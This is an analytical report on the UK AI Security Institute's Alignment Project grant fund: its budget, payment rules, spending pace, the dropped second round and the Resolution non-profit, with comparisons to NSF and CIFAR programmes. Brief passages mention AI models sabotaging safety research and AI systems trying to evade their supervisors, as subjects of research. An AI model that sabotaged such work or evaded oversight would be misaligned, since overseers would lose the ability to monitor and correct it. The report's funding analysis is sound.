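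CIFAR, the Canadian partner, had reserved its C$1m for Canadian research. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reported that four Canadian projects would each receive C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The first year costs C$660,000, and a second year for all four would bring the total to C$1.32m, so CIFAR would have to find more money or extend only some of them.

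Because this money was set aside, a Canadian proposal could win a grant ahead of a slightly better one from elsewhere, so the fund had no single quality cutoff. This restriction had little effect, because C$1m was only about 4 per cent of the original £15m. Other partners may have set unannounced conditions.

### The proposals that £15m could not cover

OpenAI wrote that its grant did not influence the selection process and increased the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that the fund could support in that round. If this is right, the proposals just beyond the original budget met AISI's standard. The field could then have used more than £15m in that round, and funding was limited by a lack of money, at least up to that point.

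However, a company announcing a $7.5m gift is unlikely to describe the projects it funds as mediocre, and OpenAI gains if people believe its money supports strong independent research. OpenAI also left the selection to AISI, so its confidence in the projects presumably came from AISI's reviews. Irving's post and OpenAI's announcement agree, but they probably rest on the same judgements.

The gift is somewhat better evidence than the words, because OpenAI could have spent the money on its own alignment staff or on another charity, and other donors also chose to join. But none of them had to believe that the projects were excellent. At the fund's average cost per project, £5.6m would pay for about 12, and a donor might reasonably fund that many uncertain projects in the hope that one would produce an important idea.

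AISI's review process is another reason to think the extra projects were reasonable. They had passed the first review, and AISI reported that expert reviewers had examined the full proposals in depth. But AISI published no scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the projects made possible by the next £12m were nearly as good as those the first £15m would have funded, or had only just passed.

It is harder to tell why AISI did not fund the other 41 shortlisted proposals. If Irving's gap of £13m to £17m was what AISI needed on top of the original £15m to fund all of the promising proposals, they would have cost £28m to £32m in total, or about £300,000 each. A £27m fund should then have covered 84% to 96% of them, but AISI funded 60, or about 60% of the shortlist.

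The panel may have turned down projects that AISI could have afforded, in which case the quality of applications was limiting the number of grants by the time the fund reached £27m. Or the money may have paid for fewer projects than Irving's figures imply. Some of the £27m may have been computing credits or investments in companies, and the winning projects may have cost more than the rest. If the whole £27m went to the 60 winners, they received an average of £450,000 each.

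How much more money the round could have used depends on which of these possibilities is true. If the panel rejected most of the 41 on quality, good projects could have used only the unfilled part of Irving's gap, between £1m and £5m. If all 41 were good enough and cost as much as the average winner, they could have used another £18m.

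## How fast could the UK money be spent, and how much has been?

AISI meant the Alignment Project to spend quickly. It asked winners to start work within about a month of hearing the result, and recommended that projects it funded itself last only four to six months. But the list of winners came out about three months after AISI had planned to notify them. There is no known public figure for how much AISI has paid grantees under any of its three funds, though its rules and timetable limit how much it can have spent so far.

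### The rules that set the pace

AISI pays Alignment Project grants monthly in arrears and covers all eligible costs, including salaries, computing and a share of rent and administration. It asks for a "full audit trail" for staff time, so a university has to record who worked on the project and when. If a milestone report is late, the payment is presumably late too, but the university still has to pay salaries on time.

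Most universities can pay their staff from other income until AISI reimburses them, but a small non-profit may have no other income. Suppose one wins £450,000 for a 12-month project and spends £37,500 a month. If AISI pays for each month's work at the end of the following month, the non-profit must find £75,000 before it receives anything, unless AISI agrees to pay in advance.

The funding agreement also fixes an end date. A team that expects to miss it has to warn AISI, and if the team can't finish, the funders may stop paying or ask for some of the money back. The agreement ends if the lead researcher moves to another university. Grants can't pay for training or for equipment that a team will mostly use after the project is over.

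AISI recommended that projects it funded directly last 4 to 6 months, and that projects across the fund as a whole last 6 to 24 months, but it did not enforce either range strictly. Applicants may have found the two ranges confusing, since one applicant asked about a "4-18 month project duration", which matches neither.

The length of a grant limits how much money a team can use. At £10,000 per person per month, including overheads, a team of four costs £240,000 for six months and £960,000 for two years. Sixty such teams could use £14.4m in six-month grants or £57.6m in two-year grants, at the same monthly rate of spending. A team of four could not sensibly spend £1m in six months unless it needed a great deal of computing.

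The Challenge Fund had the same rules on payment and starting dates. By June 2025 AISI promised to answer an expression of interest within two to four weeks, allow about two weeks to refine the proposal, and make a decision within four weeks after that. This timetable totalled 8 to 10 weeks, whereas the process could have taken 28 to 30 weeks under the fund's earlier terms.

### Does the budget year explain the short projects?

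British government departments have annual budgets that end on 31 March, and they can't automatically keep money they haven't spent by then. A project that began in December 2025 would have to last less than four months if AISI wanted to pay for it entirely out of its 2025-26 budget.

Several details fit this explanation. The shorter range applied only to AISI's own money. If AISI had thought that short projects were best for alignment research, it would presumably have recommended the same length for projects that its partners paid for. When applicants asked to start later, AISI twice gave a future financial year as an example of a reason. One of the Challenge Fund's notices on Contracts Finder also lists 1 April 2026, the first day of the next financial year, as both the start and the end of the contract. The date may be a placeholder, since a research project would not last one day, but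 it could also mean that officials had the year end in mind.

The end of the budget year on 31 March can't explain why AISI recommended projects of up to six months. To finish by then, a six-month project would have had to start by 1 October, two weeks before full proposals were due. Even a four-month project might have overrun. Under the dates in AISI's guidance, a team that heard it had been funded on 5 November, took two weeks to sign and started at once would have begun on 19 November and finished on 19 March. A team that heard on 19 November and used all the time allowed would have begun on 17 December and finished in mid-April.

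AISI had also funded projects across financial years before. Its 12-month systemic safety grants were due to start on 5 February 2025, about eight weeks before the financial year ended. DSIT as a whole makes much larger multi-year commitments. According to the National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025), the department had £21.7bn of forward commitments in long-term contracts that it could not cancel, about a third of its allocation for 2025-26 to 2028-29.

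Payment in arrears has little effect on which year the spending falls in, because government accounts count a cost when the grantee does the work. Work done in March belongs to the old financial year even if AISI pays for it in April. Late starts, however, push spending into the next year.

The budget year probably influenced the recommendation without determining it. AISI's four-year funding settlement begins in April 2026, so when AISI wrote the rules in mid-2025, it may have been surer of its money for that year than for later ones. It may also have wanted results quickly because AI was changing so fast. AISI does not seem to have given its reasons.

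### A team that has to hire

University research projects often depend on a postdoctoral researcher whom the university hires after winning the grant. At AISI's webinar in August 2025, an applicant objected that starting two weeks after a decision in mid-November "does not allow time for recruitment of any researchers", and that any delay would reduce the time left for the project. Another asked whether to budget for postdocs at all, or only for the lead professor's time.

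AISI replied that teams could include recruitment time in their proposed timelines, and that it would not reject a strong proposal solely because the team had to hire. It had no preference between funding postdocs and professors. It would also consider a March 2026 start, or a delay for new faculty who were still hiring, if applicants asked for this in their proposals.

Suppose a professor wins £240,000 for a two-year project. The budget includes £2,000 a month for the professor's time and £8,000 a month for a postdoc. The award letter arrives on 19 November 2025, the university signs on 3 December and the project formally starts on 17 December. The university advertises the post in January, interviews in February and makes an offer in March. The person it chooses has to serve a notice period and get a visa, and arrives on 1 June 2026.

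If the project still ends on 17 December 2027, the postdoc works for 18½ months instead of 24, so the project costs £196,000 and leaves £44,000 unspent. The underspend is proportionally larger early on. By 31 March 2026 the budget implied costs of £35,000, but the professor's work has cost only £7,000, a fifth of that amount. This happens even though the professor is doing the agreed work and the university has hired at a normal speed.

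A six-month project on the same timetable would end on 17 June, about two weeks after the postdoc arrived. AISI is willing to accept a later start. If the project starts on 1 June instead, the postdoc can work for all six months and the university can use the whole budget, but AISI then spends nothing on the project in the first financial year. A six-month job would also still be unattractive to a good researcher who had to move to another city for it.

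The ban on paying for training makes hiring even harder. An economist who is new to alignment will probably attract other economists as candidates, and whoever is hired will have to learn about AI safety on the job.

Short grants with quick starts therefore suit teams that already have the people, such as a non-profit with researchers on its payroll or a laboratory with a postdoc whose last grant is running out. Those teams can spend at once, but some of the money only moves existing alignment researchers between projects. Hiring someone from outside the field adds capacity, but the team then spends almost none of the grant for several months. A funder that judged its programme by first-year spending would prefer the teams that add the fewest people to the field.

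### When did the winners start?

AISI planned to notify every winner by 19 November 2025 and have most of them start by 17 December. On 27 November Irving was still publicly asking for money to fund promising proposals, so AISI had probably not made all of its decisions by then. It published the list of winners in February 2026, 10 to 15 weeks after the last planned decision date.

It is unclear when the winners were told. AISI gave no notification or start dates when it announced the 60 projects, and no public record of those dates has been found. Governments often sign grant agreements before they publish a list of winners, so some teams may have started work by February. AISI's current page for the fund describes the grants as awarded "in 2025", which may mean that some winners heard before the end of that year, or may just refer to the year the round opened.

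The search for more money probably caused much of the delay, because AISI could not know how many projects it could fund until it had agreed terms with its new partners. If it made everyone wait, the 33 or so projects that the original £15m could have covered were delayed by up to three months so that about 27 more could have grants. That was probably worthwhile for the field, though it was hard on any team that had lined up a researcher to start in December.

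How much the winners can have spent depends heavily on when they started. The table shows the share of a project's cost that a team would have spent by two dates if it spent at a steady rate. The rows assume that the project started on AISI's original timetable, soon after the February announcement, or after three more months of hiring.

| Work starts | 6-month project, by 31 March 2026 | 24-month project, by 31 March 2026 | 6-month project, by 30 November 2026 | 24-month project, by 30 November 2026 |
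|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | 58% | 15% | 100% | 48% |
| 1 March 2026 | 17% | 4% | 100% | 38% |
| 1 June 2026 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 25% |

If the whole £27m were cash for two-year projects that started on 1 March, the teams would have spent about £1.1m by the end of the financial year and about £10m by the end of November. If the projects lasted six months, the figures would be £4.5m and the full £27m. The real mix of project lengths is somewhere in between, since some of the known grants last one year and others two.

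### £27m or £30m, and how much of it was cash?

AISI has given £27m as both the amount available and the amount awarded, so it seems to have promised nearly everything it raised. Researchers who ran the fund at AISI and later founded a non-profit have since called it a £30m project. Currency conversion does not explain the difference, because £27m was about $36m at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's gift.

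The fund may have grown a little after February. AISI's current page refers to "over 60" projects and "over £27 million", which would be consistent with a few late awards. Another £3m would pay for six or seven projects at the average of £450,000. Or the researchers may have rounded up. The £3m is small compared with the uncertainty about how much of the total was money.

AWS's computing credits, worth up to £5m, seem to have been additional to the original £15m, although news reports left this unclear. AISI told applicants that it had £15m to distribute to successful proposals, and in a separate answer it mentioned "a substantial compute budget with AWS and other providers". But when AISI announced the £27m, it wrote that this funding would support people, time and computing, so the larger total may include credits.

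Only about £6m of the £27m is definitely cash from known donors. OpenAI described its £5.6m as a grant, and CIFAR's C$1m is worth roughly £0.5m. That leaves about £21m, or about £16m if the £27m includes AWS's credits, for which neither the donor nor the form is public. Most of this is probably cash, since AISI and several of the other partners normally give grants.

Shares in companies are probably a small part of the total. Companies were to receive investments instead of grants, but AISI called all 60 winners "grant awardees". It may have used the term loosely, and it has not published a breakdown.

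The form of the funding affects how much of it researchers can use. A professor can't pay a postdoc with cloud credits, and a mathematician working on proofs may need very few of them. AISI now also offers API credits, which pay for using an AI company's models over the internet. Both kinds of credit are valuable to a team that runs large experiments, but £5m of them could go partly unused even in a field that needed another £5m in cash.

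### AISI's budget and DSIT's accounts

AISI puts its funding at £66m per financial year. The DSIT annual report for 2025-26 gives a total of £240m for the four years from April 2026, or £60m a year on average. The two figures may not cover the same costs, because the £240m is part of DSIT's research and development budget and AISI may have other costs outside it. Either way, the settlement does not provide enough growth for AISI to greatly expand its grants without cutting something else.

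Grants have been a modest part of this budget. The first phase of the systemic grants and the Challenge Fund had £9m between them, about 14 per cent of one year's funding, and AISI would have spread that over more than one year. The Alignment Project's original £15m, not all of which came from AISI, was less than a quarter of one year's funding.

AISI's actual spending is much harder to find. DSIT's summary of spending by main area lists bodies such as the Met Office and the UK Space Agency but not AISI, which must be included in a broader category. The capital budget in DSIT's memorandum to Parliament for 2025-26 has no separate line for AISI either. Parliamentary answers do not seem to give the figure.

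DSIT also publishes a monthly list of its payments over £25,000, with the date, supplier, spending area and amount. In principle, anyone can use these lists to trace grants to universities. The March 2025 list, for example, shows that Durham University received about £383,000 on 24 March and £510,000 on 28 March from the department's digital infrastructure programmes.

But the lists would miss many of AISI's grants even if DSIT kept them complete and accurate. A £200,000 seed grant paid in 12 equal monthly instalments comes to about £16,700 a month, which is below the threshold. An average Alignment Project grant of £450,000 spread over two years is also below it, at £18,750 a month, but the same grant spread over one year would appear, at £37,500 a month. Adding up the listed payments would therefore undercount AISI's spending, especially on the longest projects.

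Some of the Alignment Project's £27m may never pass through DSIT, so even a complete record of DSIT's payments might not account for all of it. Applicants were to sign agreements with "the funder(s)", which would allow partners to pay directly, and Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer OpenAI's grant.

The UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* announces that responsibility for AISI will pass to the Cabinet Office, so the spending may appear in a different department's accounts from 2026-27. Many of the Alignment Project's costs fall in that year, and tracking them may require combining the accounts of both departments.

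### Slow administration or too few good projects?

DSIT underspends, but its totals reveal little about AISI. The National Audit Office found that the department spent £735.5m less than its estimate in 2024-25. DSIT reported a gap of £862.5m in 2025-26. Well over half of that was in day-to-day costs that are hard to predict, such as foreign exchange gains and losses.

The capital budget is more relevant, because British budgets count most research spending as capital. DSIT underspent it by £132.4m, or about 1 per cent, and attributed £21.3m of this to a supercomputer project in its AI Group. DSIT did not mention AISI in its explanation, but the items it listed add up to only about £104m, which leaves £28m unexplained. If £5m of AISI's grants had been delayed until the next year, DSIT would have had little reason to mention it, because that is only about 0.03 per cent of the capital budget.

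Even a reliable figure for AISI's underspend could reflect either slow paperwork or a shortage of good projects. If paperwork delays good projects that the funder has already chosen, the awarded sum is close to the announced sum, and only the paid sum lags behind, catching up as the projects finish. If too few projects meet the funder's standards, the awarded sum itself stays below the announced sum.

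By this test, slow spending in the Alignment Project would not mean that good projects were scarce. AISI awarded about as much as it raised, so if little money had gone out by 31 March 2026, the reason was late decisions, late starts or payment in arrears. The test assumes that AISI did not lower its standards to use up the budget, which readers cannot check from the payment figures.

The systemic grants also passed the test, because AISI filled all 20 places in the first phase. AISI never invited bids for the rest of the £8.5m. The test cannot be applied to the Challenge Fund without the total that AISI awarded.

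Delays in hiring are the hardest to classify, because different causes can produce the same underspend. If a university gets 40 good applications for a postdoc position and still takes six months to fill it, its procedures are slow, and the field could use more money as soon as they improve. If it advertises twice and finds nobody suitable, the field is short of people, and a larger grant would mostly help one team outbid another. AISI could tell these cases apart, because its research sponsors typically hold monthly calls with grantees and teams must report on their milestones.

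## Why did the Alignment Project not open a second round in 2026?

AISI has not given a reason, but the main one is probably that researchers who ran the fund left. In February 2026 AISI promised a second round for that summer, and by August it had dropped the plan. Between those dates, its chief scientist and other members of the team that ran the fund announced a new non-profit, Resolution, which later won a private grant more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. The explanation is an inference from this timing and from how much the fund depended on those researchers.

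### From "this summer" to "unlikely"

When the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the 60 grants on 19 February, it wrote that applications for the next round would open in the summer, and the UK government gave the same timing. Neither gave a budget for that round. AISI had promised nearly all of the £27m to the first round, so a second would have needed new money. In March, AISI's *Our priority research areas*, a list of research questions for applicants, still carried a notice that AISI expected to reopen the fund in summer 2026.

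By 13 August AISI had changed the notice to say that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to run further academic grant programmes. The word "academic" may mean that the next grants will exclude the companies and non-profits that could apply to the Alignment Project. AISI told readers to check its general grants page for news. At the end of May, that page still advertised the Challenge Fund, which had closed ten months earlier.

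AISI does not appear to have opened a new call since. Its blog index, *Updates on AISI's work*, lists 36 posts between the announcement of the 60 grants and 26 October 2026, and none announces a grant programme. This is weak evidence, because AISI did not use the blog to launch the Challenge Fund or the Alignment Project.

### The people who left

Irving announced the move in May 2026 in *Reflections on AISI*, giving family reasons for returning to the San Francisco Bay Area. Irving planned to start a non-profit there, stay on as an adviser to AISI and help find a successor. Irving called AISI a favourite job and thought the friction of working in government had eased in many ways. The post does not mention the Alignment Project, and nothing in it suggests a quarrel over grants.

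The new organisation launched within weeks under the name Sequent, as Clark reported in *Import AI 461* in June. It later became Resolution. Three of its seven founders came from AISI: Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau. The other four came from Timaeus, a small group that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks learn. Resolution wrote that more researchers were joining from AISI's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project.

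Irving's departure alone might not have stopped a second round. By the end of Irving's time at AISI, only about a fifth of Irving's technical advice was on alignment, and the rest went to most of AISI's other research teams. Losing several members of the alignment team at once was probably more disruptive, though AISI has not said how many stayed.

AISI could also have decided first to spend less on outside alignment research, which would have given people who wanted to expand that research a reason to leave. There is no direct evidence for this, and Irving's stated reason counts slightly against it.

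The AI Security Institute (AISI) still has an alignment group. In October 2026 it listed eight vacancies, including one in that group for someone to lead work on the risks of AI agents. It was also looking for research directors and for researchers to test models for misalignment. None of the job titles mentioned grants.

### How much work would a second round have been?

In a second round, AISI's researchers would have had to read new forms and sponsor new teams while still supporting the first 60 projects.

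Suppose a sponsor needs 15 minutes to read a form, two days to help a shortlisted team and half a day a month to follow a running project. If a second call drew 800 forms, reading them would take 200 hours. Finishing in one week, as AISI had planned for the first round, would require five or six people working full time. Helping 101 shortlisted teams within four weeks would take 202 days, or about ten people full time. Following the first 60 projects would occupy another one and a half people throughout. The real figures may be half as large, but a team that had just lost several experienced members would still struggle.

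Outside reviewers could have done some of this work. For the systemic safety grants, AISI used more than 150 reviewers for just over 300 applications. At the same ratio, 800 applications would need about 400 reviewers. AISI could draw on lawyers, doctors and engineers to judge proposals on systemic safety, but far fewer people can judge a proposal on a topic like the theory of AI debate, and many of them would want to apply for grants too. The 60 winners have enlarged the pool of possible reviewers, though they may also want another grant.

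Sponsoring a project also takes much longer than reviewing a proposal, which can be done in an afternoon. Some first-round projects last two years and will probably run into 2028. When their sponsor leaves in mid-2026, someone else has to learn what the team is trying to do, which milestones matter and what has already failed. AISI's remaining staff therefore had good reason to look after the existing teams before inviting more.

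If this is why AISI dropped the round, the limit was its own researchers' time rather than a lack of good proposals. Researchers' time may also have limited the Challenge Fund.

### Money and priorities

AISI may have had too little money for a second round in 2026. Half the cost of a two-year project that started in March 2026 falls in the financial year 2026-27, so AISI was still paying for its share of the first round when the second was due to open. Its budget of about £60m a year also has to cover staff and testing.

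The government announced a package of AI spending on 24 October, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Ingham (2026) reported in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* that it included £120m for AISI. According to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), that money is for testing AI systems, research and technical standards. It came too late to affect the decision AISI had made by August. But if AISI didn't open a second round because it was short of money, it should now be able to open another call in 2027. If it doesn't, the reason was probably something else.

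Alignment grants do not seem to be a high priority for the government. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on four guardrails for AI. The first was that AI does what people want and that they can step in when it goes wrong, which is close to a definition of alignment and oversight. The same announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), included £500m of new money, but it was for cyber defence, testing frontier models, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

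AISI's priorities may also have shifted. About a third of its 36 blog posts after the February announcement were about cyber-attacks or cyber defence. AISI was still interested in misalignment, and several other posts dealt with it, for example with whether models would sabotage safety research. But that work was mostly about detecting misalignment, which AISI's own testers can do, whereas the Alignment Project paid outsiders to find ways to prevent it.

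Changes in AISI's leadership are harder to connect with the decision. When Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director, Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* said the appointment appeared to cement a focus on national security. But after he took over, AISI enlarged the Alignment Project and promised a second round. By November 2026 AISI had two new directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, according to their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). It is unclear when they took charge, so they may have made the decision or inherited it.

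Another possible reason is a lack of money from the project's partners. None of the first round's private donors is known to have pledged anything for a second. Microsoft joined the coalition in February, but the new collaboration it began with AISI in May was on evaluation, safeguards and societal resilience. In October OpenAI and Anthropic offered Britain's planned AI biosecurity lab up to £200m between them, all in credits, model access and technical support rather than cash.

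None of these explanations implies that AISI had run out of good proposals, and the same is true of the second phase of the systemic grants, which it never opened.

### A $160m grant to one organisation

While AISI's applicants waited, its former chief scientist raised far more money for Resolution than the Alignment Project had. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, granted Resolution $160m (about £120m). That is half of AISI's settlement for the four years from April 2026 and, by Transformer's count, about 13 times what the funder spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

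Of the total, $108m is a base grant. The other $52m, which is more than the Alignment Project's entire funding, depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now, though Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources if its early work succeeds.

| | Alignment Project, first round | Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution |
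|---|---|---|
| Amount | £27m (about $36m) | $160m (about £120m) |
| Recipients | 60 projects in eight countries | one organisation, mainly in Berkeley |
| Time to a decision | 16 weeks from launch planned; 29 weeks until the public list | six weeks from first conversation |
| Typical recruit | researchers from many fields, including newcomers to alignment | experienced researchers and engineers |

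Because part of the funding is conditional, Coefficient Giving did not have to know in advance how many good people Resolution could find. If Resolution hires well, it can get more money, and if it doesn't, Coefficient Giving can spend up to $52m elsewhere. AISI also tied payments to milestones, but it set aside no extra money for a project that found twice as much useful work to do.

The six weeks are less impressive given that Coefficient Giving had one proposal to consider, from well-known researchers, while AISI had more than 800. Deciding quickly on one large grant saves a lot of reviewing, but the outcome then depends on whether the funder judged one group correctly.

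### One large organisation or 60 small projects?

Resolution aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It gave no end date for the £120m grant, but if the money lasted four years and Resolution employed 60 people on average, the grant would pay for 240 person-years of work at £500,000 each. If the Alignment Project's £27m were all cash, it would pay for 225 person-years at £10,000 per person per month. On these assumptions, the two would pay for about the same amount of researchers' time, but Resolution's would cost more than four times as much.

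The difference would go mainly on computing and higher pay. Resolution pays well above academic and non-profit rates, though it doesn't try to match the shares that AI companies offer. It also plans to rely heavily on AI systems to run experiments and work on proofs. If that greatly increases what each researcher can do, the field can use much more money without many more people. The founders are not confident that this increase will come in time. They expect AI systems to make mistakes that are hard to catch, especially in work that requires judging which questions are worth asking.

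The founders' main argument for a large organisation is that different lines of research need each other. One example is debate, a proposed method of supervising very capable AI in which two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge decides between them. Game theorists may show that honest argument is the best strategy for both sides once neither can gain by changing its approach, but that result is useless if practical training never leads the systems to that point. Learning theorists can help show where training will lead, so the two groups need to work together. The founders argue that if separate organisations exchange ideas only every six months, and superintelligence is a few years away, those organisations will have very few chances to build on each other's work.

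Size also helps with security and funding. AI companies may refuse to share their newest models with outsiders who can't protect them. Sixty university groups can't each build a secure facility, but one organisation can spread the cost of a facility over all its projects. A large donor would also find one organisation easier to deal with.

Small grants are easiest to justify when nobody knows which approach will work. A Yale economics professor can take an Alignment Project grant without leaving Yale, but would be unlikely to move to Berkeley for a job. Sixty teams under separate leaders are also less likely to share the same mistaken assumption. Resolution's founders accept part of this argument and plan to give a handful of research directors wide freedom over their own teams, to preserve the focus and independence that make small groups work.

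Resolution can regrant part of the base grant to alignment researchers elsewhere or to shared infrastructure for the field. People who used to choose projects for AISI may therefore soon choose them with private money. Resolution has called this budget "small" but has not given a figure.

### Too few people to lead

Six months before the launch, Irving was asking donors for another £13m to £17m. When they announced Resolution, however, he and the other founders wrote that one of the bottlenecks to using funding was "the shortage of experienced researchers to be part of founding teams", and admitted that they might make it worse by recruiting the same people.

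The admission makes the claim more credible because it is unflattering to their own project, but they gave no figures. The claim is also about people who could start new organisations. An established professor who wants £450,000 for a postdoc and some computing doesn't need a founding team. So the field could be short of people to lead a second or third Resolution and still have many good university projects that lack funding, as Irving's earlier appeal suggested.

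Resolution will add fewer researchers to the field than it hires. If it hires 60 people and 40 of them already worked on alignment, it has brought in 20 new researchers, and other groups have 40 posts to fill. It does not currently plan to hire people who need much supervision, and the founders acknowledged that this could reduce opportunities for younger researchers. They are talking to other organisations about training and posts for that group. Until someone provides these, the field will have trouble producing its next leaders.

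The same shortage affects funders, because most people who can tell a promising alignment proposal from a weak one could be doing the research themselves. When AISI's sponsors moved to Resolution, some of the time they had spent on grant-making went to research instead. A government that wants to fund many small projects needs enough of these people on its staff, and it now has to compete for them with a privately funded employer that pays well.

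## What do the records of other public funders show?

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded more safety projects in its first round than it had planned. At ARIA, a programme director cancelled an £18m grant because AI models were improving faster than expected. Canada had awarded roughly C$4m of its C$27m by March 2026. None of these funders is known to have run out of good proposals. But none has application counts like AISI's, so their records show more about how a programme's design affects its spending than about how many good researchers still need funding.

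### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in the United States

NSF announced its programme in February 2023 after a year of negotiation, according to *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its partners were Open Philanthropy and a closely tied foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy contributed $5m, but it is unclear whether the programme's $20m total includes this. To avoid conflicts of interest, NSF barred employees of either partner from taking part in proposals, even as unpaid collaborators.

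NSF planned to spend $10m in each of two financial years. Each year it would fund up to five "foundation" projects, at up to $800,000 each over up to three years, and up to four "synergy" projects, at up to $1.5m each over up to four years. At those maximums the grants would total exactly $10m a year, so NSF seems to have worked out the number of awards from the budget before it saw any proposals, much as AISI settled on 20 seed grants in advance.

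NSF required every proposal to explain in plain English what safety meant for the system under study and under what conditions it would stay safe. Teams that wanted one of the larger grants also had to experiment on a real system, or NSF would return their proposal without review. NSF wanted to prevent failures such as a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", which describes misalignment well. It also welcomed methods for inspecting the internal logic of a model. It excluded research on defending systems against attackers, and research that made systems safer only by making them more accurate.

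In the first round NSF funded 11 projects for $10.9m, an average of about $990,000 each. Its limits on the number of foundation and synergy projects added up to nine, so it must have exceeded at least one of them. Eight foundation and three synergy projects with maximum funding would cost exactly $10.9m, but other combinations are possible.

The two extra projects suggest that NSF had no trouble finding proposals it liked. Michael Littman, who ran one of the NSF divisions involved, told Federal News Network that it had received what appeared to be "some really fantastic proposals", but an official is unlikely to publicly criticise the applicants to a new programme. No count of proposals has come to light for either round, so NSF may have funded 11 out of 40 or 11 out of 400.

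Few of the 11 projects are about alignment. A Harvard team is looking for mathematical assurances that generative AI systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended. A team at UCLA and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is working on ways to check and enforce safety rules in models that generate sequences such as text, and one of its stated goals is alignment with human values. Princeton's project is a borderline case because the supervisor it is developing, which watches a robot and steps in when necessary, is similar to AI control, but AI control also has to deal with systems that try to evade their supervisor.

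Most of the others concern the reliability of machines in the physical world, such as power grids and self-driving cars. For example, Nikolai Matni and George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania planned to test their methods on a four-legged robot in a search-and-rescue scenario. According to *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023), they would train the robot on problems they could predict and then send it out to meet some they couldn't. If it slipped on a patch of oil, it would record what happened, and they would use that data in the next round of training. Matni wanted a theory of which data are most useful for teaching a robot about safety, because a robot learns very little from hours of walking on flat ground.

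A robot falls over on oil because its training did not cover that situation, not because it has the wrong goal. Methods for noticing such situations may also help with alignment, because a model could behave well in training and badly in new circumstances. But the connection is indirect, so counting the whole $10.9m as alignment funding would be misleading.

NSF's rules partly explain the choice of subjects. The call asked for precise definitions and tests on real systems, which was likely to attract roboticists because safety is much easier to define precisely for a robot than for a chatbot. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop for the programme's grantees and other researchers, gave the example of a small drone that must not hit the ceiling. A researcher can define the drone's permitted positions and try to prove that it never leaves them,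 but nobody has an equally clear definition of a safe conversation.

Most of the grantees had backgrounds in control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems, which are machines that software controls. The workshop's organisers invited specialists in machine-learning theory and language processing to fill the gaps in expertise. Alur and colleagues argued that government should pay for this research because companies find it hard to make money from safety and so give it less priority. Many participants stood to gain from such funding, but the argument is plausible for research that benefits everyone.

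### What happened to the second round?

NSF's second deadline was 16 January 2024, and it funded projects from that round. NSF required every title to include the programme's initials, SLES, so the grants are fairly easy to recognise. CPS-VO lists one of them, *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, under Kyriakos Vamvoudakis at Georgia Tech. It runs from October 2024 to September 2027, so it almost certainly comes from the second round.

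The number of second-round projects and their total cost are harder to find. If NSF kept to $20m overall, it had $9.1m left, enough for about nine projects of the same average size. A reader could probably find the real total by searching NSF's public awards database for the initials and adding up the amounts. Counting the awards could count some projects more than once, because NSF may list a separate award for each university in a collaboration.

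If that total was about $9m, NSF found enough good proposals two years in a row. A much smaller total could mean that the best teams had already won grants in the first round, or that NSF had less money to spend, since it had promised the $20m only "subject to availability of funds".

NSF does not appear to have renewed the programme. The original call had only two deadlines, and NSF has since archived the programme's page. NSF had never promised a third round, so the lack of one does not show that it was disappointed. At the time of the February 2025 workshop, many projects had two or more years left to run, so it was too early to judge most of the results.

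NSF may be involved in a successor. According to Granted AI, a commercial website about research funding, NSF and DARPA, the American military's research agency, were planning a scheme called AI Forge in 2026. It would give universities grants of about $750,000 to $3m for projects of up to a year. These details are provisional because they come from the company's blog, not from either agency. The planners reportedly began by asking universities about their AI expertise and computing equipment, which would suggest they were trying to measure the supply of researchers before deciding how to spend the money.

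### Did NSF cut any of the grants?

In 2025 the Trump administration ended many research grants. COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* reported that NSF had terminated 1,752 grants, worth $1.4bn, by 21 May. Nearly half were in science education, and far fewer were in computing. *NSF Summary* by Grant Witness, a project that tracks the cuts, counted 85 terminated grants worth $44.6m in the computing directorate, which ran the safety programme. The summary covers only 1,043 grants in all, so the computing total may be higher.

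No source confirms that NSF cut any particular grant from the safety programme. But at least four of the 11 first-round projects have a team at a university that lost other NSF grants, at least temporarily. AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) reported that NSF had ended nearly 200 grants to Harvard. On 1 August 2025 NSF suspended grants to UCLA, and on 13 August a federal judge ordered it to restore them, according to UCLA. In April 2026 NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, a partner in two of the 11 projects.

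Grant Witness (2026) explained that suspensions, even indefinite ones, do not appear in public grant records because they are not final decisions. It also noted that NSF had not updated its public list of terminated grants since June 2025. The safety projects may therefore all be intact, or one or two may have stopped without public notice.

Grant Witness considered the Berkeley suspensions an attempt to target the university broadly after its staff had won earlier court cases. Two of the 18 grants had already been terminated in 2025 and restored by court order. If any safety grants were affected at these universities, the unspent money would not show whether the researchers could have used it well.

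### Canada's programme at CIFAR

Canada has C$27m for a standing programme, so CIFAR can open a new call without waiting for the government to announce more money. So far, CIFAR has given one-year Catalyst Grants of C$100,000, run a separate call for sociotechnical projects, and contributed to the Alignment Project.

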